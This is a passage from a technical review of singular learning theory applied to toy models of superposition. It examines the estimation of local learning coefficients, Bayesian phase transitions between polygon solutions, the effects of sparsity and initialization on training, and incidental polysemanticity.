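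Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by counting free parameters. Silencing a corner frees its length and bias, which lowers λ. If two neighbouring corners are silenced, other vectors can move within a quarter of the plane without any effect. A positive bias on an unused feature raises λ, because it has to take an exact value. At a square with four silenced corners and no positive biases, every output is off for every input. No small change to the weights affects the loss there, so λ is exactly 0, and the estimate was 0.000.

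The estimates were somewhat high at the points with known values: 7.7 for the 5-gon (exact value 7), 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon (exact value 8.5) and 9.0 for the 6-gon (exact value 8.5). The 9.9 can't be correct, because λ can't exceed 9, half the number of parameters.

### Why high-loss points get low estimates

When Chen and colleagues used the same settings everywhere, some of the most degenerate squares (those with the most freedom to move) had negative estimates, although the true λ cannot be negative. This happens because sampling runs that start from these squares often move to a lower loss. For example, with n = 1,000 the factor nβ is 145. If a run starts at a loss of 0.264 and the sampled weights have an average loss of 0.25, the estimate is 145 × (0.25 − 0.264), or about −2.

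For their separate estimates, Chen and colleagues ran ten sampling chains at each point and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the point itself. They chose the step size by hand so that most chains passed. Tuning the step size by hand isn't practical during training, because nobody knows in advance which critical point the run will approach next, so they kept the fixed settings for the training curves. They argued that the order of these estimates is still correct even where their values are not.

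The order is less certain than this suggests, because the opposing steps in loss and estimated λ could be partly an effect of the estimation method. When a sampler starts at a high loss, the loss has more room to fall during sampling, and any fall lowers the estimate. High-loss points would therefore tend to get low estimates even if λ were the same everywhere.

The transition 4⁺ → 5 is a good test because the volume calculation gives a fall in λ from 8 to 7, while the estimates rise from 5.8 to 7.7. With λ = 8 and n = 1,000, the average excess loss of the sampled weights should be 8/145, or about 0.055. This is far more than the barrier around the 4⁺-gon, which is only about 0.0003, and more than the 0.035 drop in loss from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon. The sampler can therefore move easily from one polygon to the other. If it started at the 4⁺-gon but spent all its time around the 5-gon, the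 estimate would be about 7 − 145 × 0.035, or 1.9, although λ is at least 7 at both points.

With n = 5,000, the average excess loss is smaller, about 0.014, but still far above the barrier. Discarding the chains that fall removes the most obvious failures, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining chains have explored the minimum for long enough to give the right value.

At least part of the rise in complexity is real, since counting parameters also shows that silencing a corner lowers λ. Going from a square with one silenced corner to an ordinary square raises λ by at least 1, because the corner's length and bias are no longer free. The exact values also confirm a rise from 7 to 8.5 for 5 → 5⁺. But they don't support the general rule that each drop in loss raises λ, and they can't be used to test it for the first six transitions in the table, because those start from points that are not local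 minima.

### Weights that are not at a minimum

The definition of λ requires a local minimum, and weights in training are rarely at one. For example, at the saddle (1, 0) of the two-feature model, the loss is lower in a wedge on the side where w_2 is negative. This wedge takes up about a fifth of any small disc around the saddle, so the volume doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, and the exponent no longer measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. On a slope, the sampler also drifts downhill, so the estimate mixes the steepness of the slope with how tightly the weights are constrained.

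Reading λ̂ only on plateaus, where the gradient is small, limits the problem. Chen and colleagues mainly interpret their curves this way, assigning each plateau to a catalogued point. But many of those plateaus lie at squares with both a silenced corner and a positive bias. These squares are not local minima, so λ is undefined there even though the loss curve looks level.

A stronger pull towards the starting weights (a larger γ) keeps the sampler nearby, but it also changes the estimate. It holds back even weights that could otherwise move freely, so the samples depend on the pull as well as on the shape of the loss. When γ is small, the samples spread widely. With the settings used for the training curves, noise moves a weight in a flat direction by about 0.6 within 500 steps, which is a large distance when the feature vectors have lengths close to 1.

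*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of volume that can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the training loss. This divergence measures how far a network's outputs move from those of the current weights. It is never negative and is zero at the current weights, so they are always at a minimum. The method needs few samples and no extra pull towards the starting point. However, it measures how freely the weights can move while the outputs stay nearly the same, and a network's outputs can change without changing its loss. Its values therefore cannot be used to check Chen and colleagues' estimates directly.

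### How well samplers recover known values

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the early test on deep linear networks compared estimates at randomly generated minima with the smallest λ among all the network's minima, even though the true value at a particular minimum can be larger. They built a benchmark with a known, exact λ at each starting point and with both more and less degenerate minima.

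The most degenerate minima came from networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The less degenerate ones came from networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because finding the exact λ for these minima requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which is too slow for larger networks. They compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and two versions that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD.

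At the most degenerate minima, every sampler could reach an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs at those step sizes failed numerically. The adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run. They were also better at ordering pairs of minima correctly, which matters most for seeing whether λ rises or falls during training.

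Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate minima but consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated it at the less degenerate minima. Chen and colleagues used SGLD, so if it behaves the same way in the toy model, it exaggerates the coefficient's rise from degenerate squares to the polygons that follow. The benchmark results may not carry over, though, because deep linear networks have no ReLU and the benchmark starts at points of lowest possible loss, not on high plateaus from which a sampler can fall to lower loss.

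Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. If the step size is too large, its estimates rise far above the maximum, which is half the number of parameters, or the calculation fails. By contrast, in a test on a small language model, plain SGLD sometimes gave wrong values that looked plausible.

No theorem yet explains why any of these samplers work as well as they do. Watanabe proved that the estimate is correct on average as n grows, but only for exact sampling within a bounded neighbourhood. The γ term makes distant weights unlikely but doesn't exclude them. Proofs that SGLD samples correctly usually assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from the origin. Deep linear networks violate this assumption, and so does the toy model, whose loss grows like the fourth power of the feature vectors' lengths.

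## Bayesian phase transitions and whether they explain the stages of training

The local learning coefficient comes from a theory of Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities based on the data. This theory has no training path, whereas gradient descent moves a single setting of the weights step by step. Chen and colleagues nevertheless proposed that the theory can explain the transitions between polygons that they saw in training.

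### The posterior and the free energy

Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), which states how probable each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. Chen and colleagues used a standard normal distribution for every weight and bias. After n training examples, the probabilities form the posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) e^(−nL_n(w))

L_n is the average loss on the n examples. Because n multiplies the loss in the exponent, the same difference in loss matters more as the dataset grows.

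To find how much of the posterior lies around a particular polygon, one adds up the probabilities of all settings in that region. The best of them has the loss L. Weighting the volume at each excess loss ε, which is proportional to ε^(λ−1), by e^(−nε) gives a total proportional to n^(−λ). The region's share of the posterior, its mass, is therefore proportional to e^(−nL) n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the mass is the local free energy:

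F = nL + λ ln n + constant

A region whose free energy is 1 lower than another's has e (about 2.7) times as much mass. Sumio Watanabe derived the formula for large n. The full version also has a ln ln n term, which Chen and colleagues treat as part of the constant.

The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the λ term grows only logarithmically. When n is small, a difference in λ can outweigh a difference in loss, so most of the posterior mass can lie around a simple solution that fits the data poorly. When n is large, the difference in loss outweighs the difference in λ. If one region has a higher loss but a lower λ than another, there is usually a critical sample size at which their free energies are equal. A Bayesian phase transition is the shift of most of the posterior mass from the first region to the second as n passes this size.

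### The 5-gon and the 6-gon

With c = 6 and r = 2, the 6-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon (ΔL = −0.02055) but a higher λ (Δλ = 1.5). The constants differ by 2.7535, because the 6-gon has larger weights and biases, which the normal prior makes less probable. The critical n solves

−0.02055 n + 1.5 ln n + 2.7535 = 0

and is about 601.

| n | Advantage of the 6-gon in loss | Its disadvantage in complexity and prior | Mass, 6-gon : 5-gon |
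| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 6.2 | 11.3 | 1 : 170 |
| 500 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 1 : 6 |
| 601 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 1 : 1 |
| 700 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 6 : 1 |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 1,700 : 1 |

The result depends on how one converts squared error into probability. Chen and colleagues define the likelihood of an example as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), so the loss in the exponent should be half the squared error. But they put the full squared errors into the formula, so the solution of 601 applies to a likelihood without the ½. With the ½, ΔL shrinks to −0.01028 and the solution rises to about 1,317.

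These two numbers are not quite consistent. Halving the error has the same effect on the exponent as halving the number of examples, so the critical n should double to 1,202. The formula gives a different value because its constant includes the prior density at each polygon but not the width of the minimum. In a direction where the loss rises as κx²/2, the mass is proportional to √(2π/(nκ)), which adds ½ ln n and ½ ln(κ/2π) to the free energy. The formula includes only the first of these terms.

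The exact loss formula gives a geometric mean curvature κ of about 0.26 over the 17 directions that raise the loss at the 6-gon, and about 0.31 over the 14 such directions at the 5-gon. The missing terms lower the difference between the constants by about 6, which on its own would move the switch from 601 to about 240.

Another effect of similar size delays the switch. The formula uses the population loss, but the posterior depends on the examples drawn. A 5-gon can leave out whichever feature is weakest in that sample. At n = 600, the squared values of a single feature add up to about 33, give or take 4, and the lowest of the six sums is typically about 5 below the average. The best 5-gon therefore fits the sample better than the population loss suggests. The two corrections partly cancel, but each is larger than the constant in the formula, so 601 is only a rough estimate of where the switch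 should occur.

### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by drawing weights from the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler. The sampler treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path until the path starts to turn back, and then picks a point along the way. For each n they generated 10 datasets, and for each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points. They discarded the first 500 steps of each chain as warm-up and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 samples per dataset.

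They sorted the samples by the number of corners of the smallest convex shape around the feature vectors and by the number of positive biases. To check the sorting, they projected the samples onto a plane, using a distance that ignores rotations and feature relabelling, and inspected samples from each cluster. Between n = 600 and n = 700, the most common arrangement changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. The 5⁺-gon appeared at both values of n but was much rarer.

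This is good evidence that the posterior goes through the predicted switch. The close match with 601 is weaker evidence for the formula, because of both the constant and the factor ½. Chen and colleagues report sampling with the likelihood that contains the ½. If their code did the same, the formula predicts 1,317 for the experiment, about twice the observed value.

The sorting became unreliable below about n = 400. The posterior was more spread out there, so more samples lay far from every catalogued polygon or near the border between two regions. Squares with silenced corners, which the sorting did not count separately, may also have made up a noticeable share of the samples. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the results in this range.

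The sampler failed at much larger n. At n = 4,000, most chains started near a 5⁺-gon and rarely left, and only one of those reached the 6-gon. The measured share of 6-gons therefore depended mostly on how many chains happened to start near the 6-gon.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer features. With c = 4, the square dominated at every n because it reconstructs every input perfectly. With c = 5, the posterior switched from the square to the 5-gon as n grew. The 4⁺-gon never dominated, although its loss is lower than the square's. According to the formula, the 5-gon overtakes the square somewhere between n = 190 and n = 380, depending on which possible value of λ is used for the square, while the 4⁺-gon overtakes the square only at about n = 650. By then, the 5-gon has more posterior mass than either of them. A switch between two regions can therefore happen even when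 neither holds most of the posterior, and Chen and colleagues count such local switches as Bayesian phase transitions too.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues conjecture that every transition in training has a Bayesian antecedent, meaning a Bayesian phase transition between the same two regions. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It requires only that a critical n exists, not that it is close to the number of examples used in training.

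Training transitions lower the loss, so whether a corresponding Bayesian transition exists depends mainly on how λ changes. If λ rises, the region with the higher loss can have more posterior mass at small n, and a critical n exists. If λ falls, the second region has both lower loss and lower λ, so a switch is possible only if the constants give the first region more mass at very small n. The hypothesis is therefore nearly equivalent to the claim that each drop in the loss raises λ.

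Chen and colleagues had only estimates of λ for the squares. They plotted the free energy of each region against n, with a band for the uncertainty in λ, and looked for points where the curves crossed. Solving the formula with their losses, constants and central values of λ gives the critical sizes below.

| Transition in training | Change in λ | Critical n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.07 | 14 |
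| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.20 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.80 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.90 | 94 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 1.66 | 190 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 1.90 | 222 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 1.24 | 237 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 1.50 | 1,595 |

Chen and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive for the first two transitions. The changes in λ are far smaller than the uncertainty of the estimates, so even their sign is unclear. The formula is also meant for large n, so it is not very reliable at n = 14 or 23.

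They conclude that the other six probably have antecedents. The critical sizes come in the same order as the transitions in training, which gives this some support. In the run 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5, for example, the first transition has a critical n of 190 and the second 237. The same holds for the other two runs with two transitions. However, the gap between 190 and 237 is too small to mean much, given the uncertainty in λ.

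The four transitions in the middle of the table, from 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ to 4⁺⁻ → 4, all start from squares that are not local minima. The free energy formula requires the best point in each region, so these critical sizes are only a rough guide.

The 4⁺ → 5 transition is a more serious case, because it is the only observed transition that adds a corner. Chen and colleagues treat it separately, with a change in λ of 2 instead of 1.24, and get a critical n of about 380. But with the values from the volume calculation, 8 for the 4⁺-gon and 7 for the 5-gon, the 5-gon has the lower free energy from about n = 5 upwards, so the transition has no meaningful Bayesian antecedent. Neither calculation is conclusive, because a posterior based on a few hundred examples spreads far beyond the shallow minimum at the 4⁺-gon, and λ at that minimum is a poor guide to the mass of the region.

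The transition 5 → 5⁺ is the only one with exact values of λ on both sides. Here the formula does give an antecedent, at n ≈ 1,595, but at that sample size the 6-gon already has far more posterior mass than either 5 or 5⁺.

The sampling experiment can't fill these gaps. Seven of the eight critical sizes lie below 400, where Chen and colleagues could not sort the samples reliably, and the eighth lies above the range they used for their main result. With c = 6, their samples clearly show only one switch, 5 → 6, which they never saw in training.

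### Why sample size is not training time

The hypothesis does not hold in reverse, because a Bayesian phase transition need not have a matching transition in training. Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they point out that two regions can be far apart or have a high barrier between them. Gradient descent needs a path from one region to the other, whereas a Bayesian phase transition depends only on how much mass each region has at different n.

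SGD is stuck at a 5-gon whose sixth output is always zero, because the sixth feature's vector gets no gradient. The No-U-Turn sampler gives every weight a random momentum, so it can still move that vector and reach the 6-gon.

Bayesian phase transitions also differ from transitions during training because they occur as n grows, whereas n is fixed during a training run. It was 1,000 in all of Chen and colleagues' runs. According to the free energy formula, the 6-gon should have about 1,700 times the mass of the 5-gon at this n, so moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon should lower the free energy, yet no run did this. The 5⁺-gon should have about 1/31 of the mass of the 5-gon, yet some runs moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which should raise the free energy.

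Under the antecedent hypothesis, a transition that SGD makes in training would also become favourable in the posterior at some sample size n, possibly one much larger than the training set. So even if the hypothesis is true, SGD need not lower the free energy at the n on which it trains. The hypothesis also rules out few transitions, since any transition that lowers the loss and raises the learning coefficient λ satisfies it.

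In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use λ to determine which of several solutions has the most posterior mass. They treat when SGD moves between these solutions as a separate question about optimization, to be studied by experiment. They also note that earlier work on the toy model did not derive a delayed transition in training on a fixed dataset.

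Their example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. They studied it in small networks with a quadratic activation that learn to add numbers modulo a prime. In their account, the network moves from a solution that memorizes the examples to a simpler one that generalizes. The training loss is close to zero at both, so the difference in the λ term gives the simpler solution more mass. Complexity falls during this transition but rises in the toy model's opposing staircases. The free energy formula allows both, so a theory of training would still have to explain which one occurs and when.

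### Testing transition times

A stronger link between the two theories would let the free energy predict how long a transition takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a hypothesis borrowed from chemistry. By the Arrhenius law, the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it. Lakkapragada proposed that the number of training steps r between two stages depends exponentially on the change in free energy:

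r ∝ e^(βΔF)

Here β is a constant that depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size. If the hypothesis holds, a plot of ln r against ΔF should be a straight line.

Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models for 4,500 steps each and estimated λ at 100 checkpoints per run. To find transitions, Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve over about 10 steps and looked for stretches in which the loss fell by at least a tenth of its total drop. The fitted line sloped upwards with this method, but downwards with a cruder one that did not smooth the curve. The transition times also fell into three clusters, which Lakkapragada suspects are partly a product of the detection method. Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

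The same test on modular addition gave a downward slope, which Lakkapragada considers consistent with the hypothesis, although the line explained little of the variation. Only 168 of the 500 networks grokked, and the analysis left out the rest, including any that would have grokked with longer training. Excluding these slow networks can distort the slope.

Even a clean result would have been hard to interpret. The paper defines ΔF as the earlier free energy minus the later one. With a positive β, the formula then predicts an upward slope, but Lakkapragada counts a downward slope as support. The estimates of λ used to calculate ΔF are also least reliable on high plateaus, where many of the toy model's transitions begin.

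The choice of ΔF has a more basic problem. In chemistry, the reaction rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states. A ball in a high valley can stay there indefinitely if the ridge around it is high enough, however deep the next valley is. Similarly, at n = 1,000, SGD does not leave the 5-gon even though the 6-gon has much lower free energy. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating free energy barriers as the next step, since it would allow a more direct test.

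### Attempts to connect SGD with the posterior

Some theoretical work connects SGD to the Bayesian posterior. SGD with a constant step size keeps moving the weights at random, and under certain conditions their distribution is similar to the posterior. *Almost Bayesian* models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are harder to reach than others. If SGD settles into a steady distribution within a region, that distribution is effectively a tempered posterior (one that weights the loss differently), adjusted for how accessible each place is.

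That adjustment matters a lot in the toy model, because the 6-gon is inaccessible from a 5-gon whose sixth output is off. The noise of SGD can also vanish where the posterior still has spread. For example, at a square in which every output is off, every gradient is zero and SGD stops, while a sampler would move away. The result in *Almost Bayesian* concerns late training, so it doesn't directly cover a run that passes through several plateaus as its loss falls.

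Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the Bayesian theory to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They proved that λ governs how a generalized posterior concentrates on particular policies, and predicted from this that SGD should move from simple policies with poor results to complex ones with better results. The proof covers only the posterior, so extending it to SGD is again a hypothesis.

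The large-n formula may also be less accurate for bigger networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory) argues that, although the formula is exact in the limit, its errors at finite n can grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters. Even in the toy model with c = 6, which has only 18 parameters, the terms the formula leaves out shift the predicted switch by hundreds of examples.

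Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026) still listed the link between Watanabe's theorem and gradient descent as an open problem, called "Opposing staircases". Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, where theorists can calculate both the plateaus and the posterior. The first task is to find a measure of complexity that makes sense at a saddle, where λ is undefined. One candidate takes the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and measures how fast it shrinks as ε does.

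This candidate would have a limited range. Near a saddle, the weights with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, so the volume around it shrinks no faster than ε. The exponent is therefore at most 1 at any saddle, however many features the network has learned. At a minimum such as the 6-gon, it is 8.5. A staircase measured this way could rise sharply at the end of training, but hardly at all from one saddle to the next.

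## How initialization, sparsity, step size and training length change the result

Where a training run starts and how large its steps are can affect whether it reaches a given polygon, but not the polygon's free energy, which depends on the data and the shape of the loss. Chen and colleagues trained only on very sparse data and kept the step size fixed. In *Toy Models of Superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis reproduced those results, then varied the sparsity and the starting weights.

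### From sparse to dense data

Neubauer and Assis kept c = 6 and r = 2 but changed the inputs. One feature is always active, and each of the other five is active with probability 1 − S, where S is the sparsity. Every active feature has the value 1. They trained from two starts at each of ten sparsities between 0.426 and 1, using 200 random seeds for each combination. One start was a square with random noise added, and the other was the hexagon that is best at S = 1. Each of the 4,000 runs lasted 20,000 epochs. Every step used all 1,024 training examples, so random batches added no noise.

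| Sparsity S | Inputs with one active feature | Shapes with the lowest loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.964 to 1 | 83% to 100% | hexagon |
| 0.938 | 73% | pentagon with one axis of symmetry |
| 0.892 | 56% | pentagon and 4-gon, about equal |
| 0.811 | 35% | various 4-gons |
| 0.671 | 14% | triangles and 4-gons |
| 0.426 | 1% | pentagon, hexagon and triangle, about equal |

The number of corners falls at first because polygons with many corners give large errors when several features are active at once. One can check this by taking the best version of each shape for S = 1 and calculating its squared error with one, two or three active features, averaged over all choices of features.

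| Shape | One active | Two active | Three active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hexagon, length 1.41, bias −1 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| Pentagon, length 1.20, bias −0.45 | 0.17 | 1.20 | 2.12 |
| Square, length 1, bias 0 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.80 |

When these errors are weighted by how often each case occurs, the pentagon's error becomes lower than the hexagon's as sparsity falls below about 0.97, and the square's becomes lower than the pentagon's below about 0.91. In the trained models, both changes occurred at slightly lower sparsity. This is expected because training can adjust the lengths and biases to the data, while the calculation keeps them fixed.

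At S = 0.426, an input has almost four active features on average. Neubauer and Assis describe two quite different solutions, each with an average squared error a little above 0.15. One is a hexagon with positive biases, and the other is a triangle in which one hidden dimension represents a single feature and the second represents the remaining five.

The linear model explains why such different shapes do equally well. On these data, its lowest possible error is 0.151 per output. It reaches this value whenever WᵀW is a projection onto a plane and the six feature vectors sum to zero. Many shapes meet these conditions, including a hexagon with vectors of length 0.58. The triangle solution has an error of 0.152. With dense data, the finished model therefore resembles the linear solution of early training, in which most features are only partly stored.

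According to an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, which Shi and colleagues cite, the two-feature model without biases can also end at an even blend of its features on dense data if both are important. Shi and colleagues also caution that diagrams of trained models show the solutions training reached, which may not be the best ones. The same applies to the table of winning shapes, which lists the best solutions found in 400 runs at each sparsity.

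### Dead features and persistent squares

The runs that started from noisy squares had a higher loss on average, mainly because of dead neurons, Neubauer and Assis's term for features whose output is zero for every input. These features typically start with a short vector and a large negative bias. They get no gradient, like the silenced corners of a square, and Neubauer and Assis used no weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero), which could have raised the bias. In one run at S = 0.671, such a feature kept its starting values for all 20,000 epochs, and the model ended as a triangle. A run at S = 0.426 lost three features this way.

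A dead feature adds more to the loss when the data are dense. At S = 0.426, each feature is active in 64.5% of inputs, so an output stuck at zero has an average squared error of 0.645. An output that always equals the feature's mean has an error of only 0.229. Some runs at this sparsity ended at a loss of about 0.25, which is worse than that of a model that always outputs the means.

Squares also persisted on data for which another shape is better. At S = 0.993, the hexagon has the lowest loss, but of the runs that started from noisy squares, the worst still ended as a 4-gon and the best reached only a pentagon, with a sixth vector close to zero.

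Runs that started at the hexagon left it more easily. At S = 0.811, they turned into 4-gons, and in the denser settings they generally reached losses close to the best that Neubauer and Assis found. One likely reason is that all six outputs of the hexagon respond to their own features, so none of them starts out dead.

The comparison between the two starts also depends on when training stops, because the hexagon looks like a poor start early on. After 526 epochs on the denser data, some runs from noisy squares had a lower loss than the runs from the hexagon. By epoch 3,243, many of the hexagon runs had dropped to much lower losses. At S = 0.426, they had settled at plateaus of about 0.25 and 0.15.

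Neubauer also tried a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.005 in a few runs. Hexagons formed more often, but these runs don't show why. With the same number of epochs, steps ten times larger cover ten times as much training time, so the runs may have got further in training. Large steps can also jump over a small barrier in the loss, or overshoot and switch a silent output back on. Running the smaller step size for 200,000 epochs would help distinguish these explanations.

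Neubauer and Assis also estimated the local learning coefficient during training. At a given sparsity, solutions with lower loss generally had higher estimates, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Neubauer and Assis advise against comparing the absolute values, which depend heavily on the sampler's settings. The bias towards low estimates at high-loss points could affect their results too.

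### Two hexagons for two kinds of data

The best hexagon in the sweep has vectors of length √2 and biases of −1, while the 6-gon in Chen and colleagues' catalogue has vectors of length 1.321 and biases of −0.618. Both are meant for inputs with exactly one active feature, but they differ because that feature's value is always 1 in the sweep and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in Chen and colleagues' earlier experiments.

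If a feature of the √2 hexagon is active with the value x, its own output is ReLU(2x − 1). The two neighbouring outputs are ReLU(x − 1), which is zero for every x up to 1, and the remaining outputs are also zero. The reconstruction is perfect at x = 1. At smaller values, the output is too low by x when x is below 1/2, and by 1 − x when x is above 1/2. Averaging the square of this error over all x gives 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

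| Hexagon | Loss when active values are always 1 | Loss when active values are uniform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length 1.414, bias −1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Length 1.321, bias −0.618 | 0.146 | 0.048 |

Each hexagon is clearly better on its own data. On uniform data, the √2 hexagon has a higher loss than the ordinary pentagon, whose loss is 0.069.

Neubauer and Assis quote a different explanation from Zhongtian Chen, who told them that the catalogue omits the √2 hexagon because it lies on a boundary where the loss formula is not analytic. The bias there is just large enough to cancel the interference between neighbours, which puts the neighbouring outputs at the kink of the ReLU. But the hexagon would not belong in the catalogue anyway, because it isn't a critical point on uniform data, where raising the biases slightly lowers the loss.

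The data also changes how many features a plane can hold. When active values are always 1 and features never occur together, a regular polygon with any number of corners can reconstruct every input exactly. With k corners, each feature's vector needs a squared length of 1/(1 − cos(360°/k)), and its bias must be 1 minus that squared length. Twenty features would need vectors of length 4.5 and biases of −19.4. On uniform data, however, an eighth corner adds more error than it removes.

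### Slow learning that looks like superposition

Longer training rarely revives a dead feature, but it can separate features that overlap because the model learns them slowly. The audit *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found such overlaps at sparsities of 0.95 and 0.99 in models with a dimension for every feature, and longer training removed them.

Rare features receive few gradients, and the overlaps between their vectors are adjusted even less often than the vectors' lengths. A feature vector can grow whenever its feature is active, which happens in 5% of inputs at the lower sparsity and 1% at the higher one. But once the ReLU has begun to remove negative interference, two vectors at an obtuse angle cause an error mainly when both features are active, which happens in 0.25% of inputs at the lower sparsity and 0.01% at the higher one. When each feature is active a fifth as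 often, such a pair is therefore pushed towards a right angle 1/25 as often.

Dimensionality is a poor way to detect vectors that have grown without separating, because random vectors already have a value typical of superposition. For 20 random vectors of equal length in 20 dimensions, D_i is about 1/(1 + 19/20), or 0.51, which is almost the same as the 1/2 of an antipodal pair. A model whose vectors haven't separated can therefore look as if it had packed its features into pairs.

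The audit's exact counts of these overlaps are less certain. Its formula for dimensionality doesn't rescale W_i to length 1, so its values equal D_i divided by ‖W_i‖². A feature at right angles to all others with a squared length of 1.4 gets 0.71 instead of 1, so the audit counts it as superposed. On dense data, the formula assigns a full dimension to each of the 160 features in a model with 20 hidden dimensions, which is impossible. The main conclusion still holds because the two formulas agree for vectors of length 1, and a fully trained model with enough hidden dimensions for its features has vectors of that length.

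The correction also affects the audit's result for 160 features in 20 dimensions at a sparsity of 0.99. The audit measured a dimensionality of about 0.08 for every feature and an average squared length of about 1.40. Multiplying the two gives a corrected D_i of 0.11, the value random directions would produce. If the D_i added up to 20, as in the trained models that Ivanov and colleagues measured, the average would be 0.125. The audit describes this result as a separate regime of "diffuse sharing", but it may be another case of unfinished training.

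### Features that share a neuron although there is room for all

Features can also share a hidden unit permanently in a model with enough units for all of them. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, traced this to chance in the starting weights. Their model is an autoencoder like the toy model, but it has no biases and at least as many hidden units as features. Each input has one active feature with the value 1. The loss is

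L = Σ_i [(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j)² + μ‖W_i‖₁]

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction and interference errors. The third is a penalty whose strength is set by μ, and ‖W_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of W_i. Rotating the hidden space changes the penalty but not the first two terms. The penalty is lowest when each feature uses a single unit.

If one ignores interference, the entry W_ik, which links feature i to hidden unit k, changes in size at the rate

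d|W_ik|/dt = 4(1 − ‖W_i‖²)|W_ik| − μ

The growth term is proportional to the size of the entry, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every entry. Large entries therefore grow while small ones shrink to zero. As the length of the vector approaches 1, the growth term weakens and more entries start to shrink. *Incidental polysemanticity* estimates that the number of nonzero entries falls as 1/(μt)² and reaches one when t is around 1/μ. The remaining entry usually belongs to the unit whose entry was largest at the start.

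Two features collide if the same unit has the largest starting entry for both. With random weights, this happens with probability 1/r. The outcome depends on the signs of the two entries.

- If the signs are the same, each feature produces a false signal at the other's output. One or both entries shrink to zero, and a feature that loses the unit has to use another.
- If the signs differ, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Nothing pushes the features apart, so they go on sharing the unit.

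There are c(c − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of all collisions have opposite signs. The expected number of shared units is therefore about

c(c − 1)/2 × 1/(2r) ≈ c²/(4r)

With c = 256, the formula predicts 64 shared units when r = 256, 16 when r = 1,024 and 4 when r = 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained models across this range, and the counts followed the formula, including the factor of 1/4. Bringing the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 units. Removing this kind of superposition by adding units therefore takes many more units than removing ordinary superposition, where one unit per feature is enough.

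The shared features form antipodal pairs with D_i = 1/2, like the pairs in a model with too few dimensions for its features. But these models have no more features than dimensions, so they are not in superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, a neuron's response to several features does not show why the features are mixed. To demonstrate superposition, one must show that a decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions.

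A reader of the post objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. The reader expected most of the sharing to disappear if they sometimes were, because two features on one unit would then cancel each other. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. They had not tested other data.

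A rough calculation suggests that existing pairs would survive some co-occurrence of their features. Suppose one member of a pair gains a small entry ε on an unused unit. The penalty rises in proportion to ε, while the error on inputs with both features falls only in proportion to ε². For small ε, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so gradient descent leaves the pair in place. The calculation doesn't cover earlier training, when co-occurrence could still prevent pairs from forming.

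Lecomte and colleagues suggest an untested way to separate two features that share a unit. One would duplicate the unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. Ideally, each copy would then take over one of the features.

The researchers published a later version as *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). According to Shi and colleagues, it shows that noise can preserve the sharing as well as a penalty can, and finds shared units in trained models.

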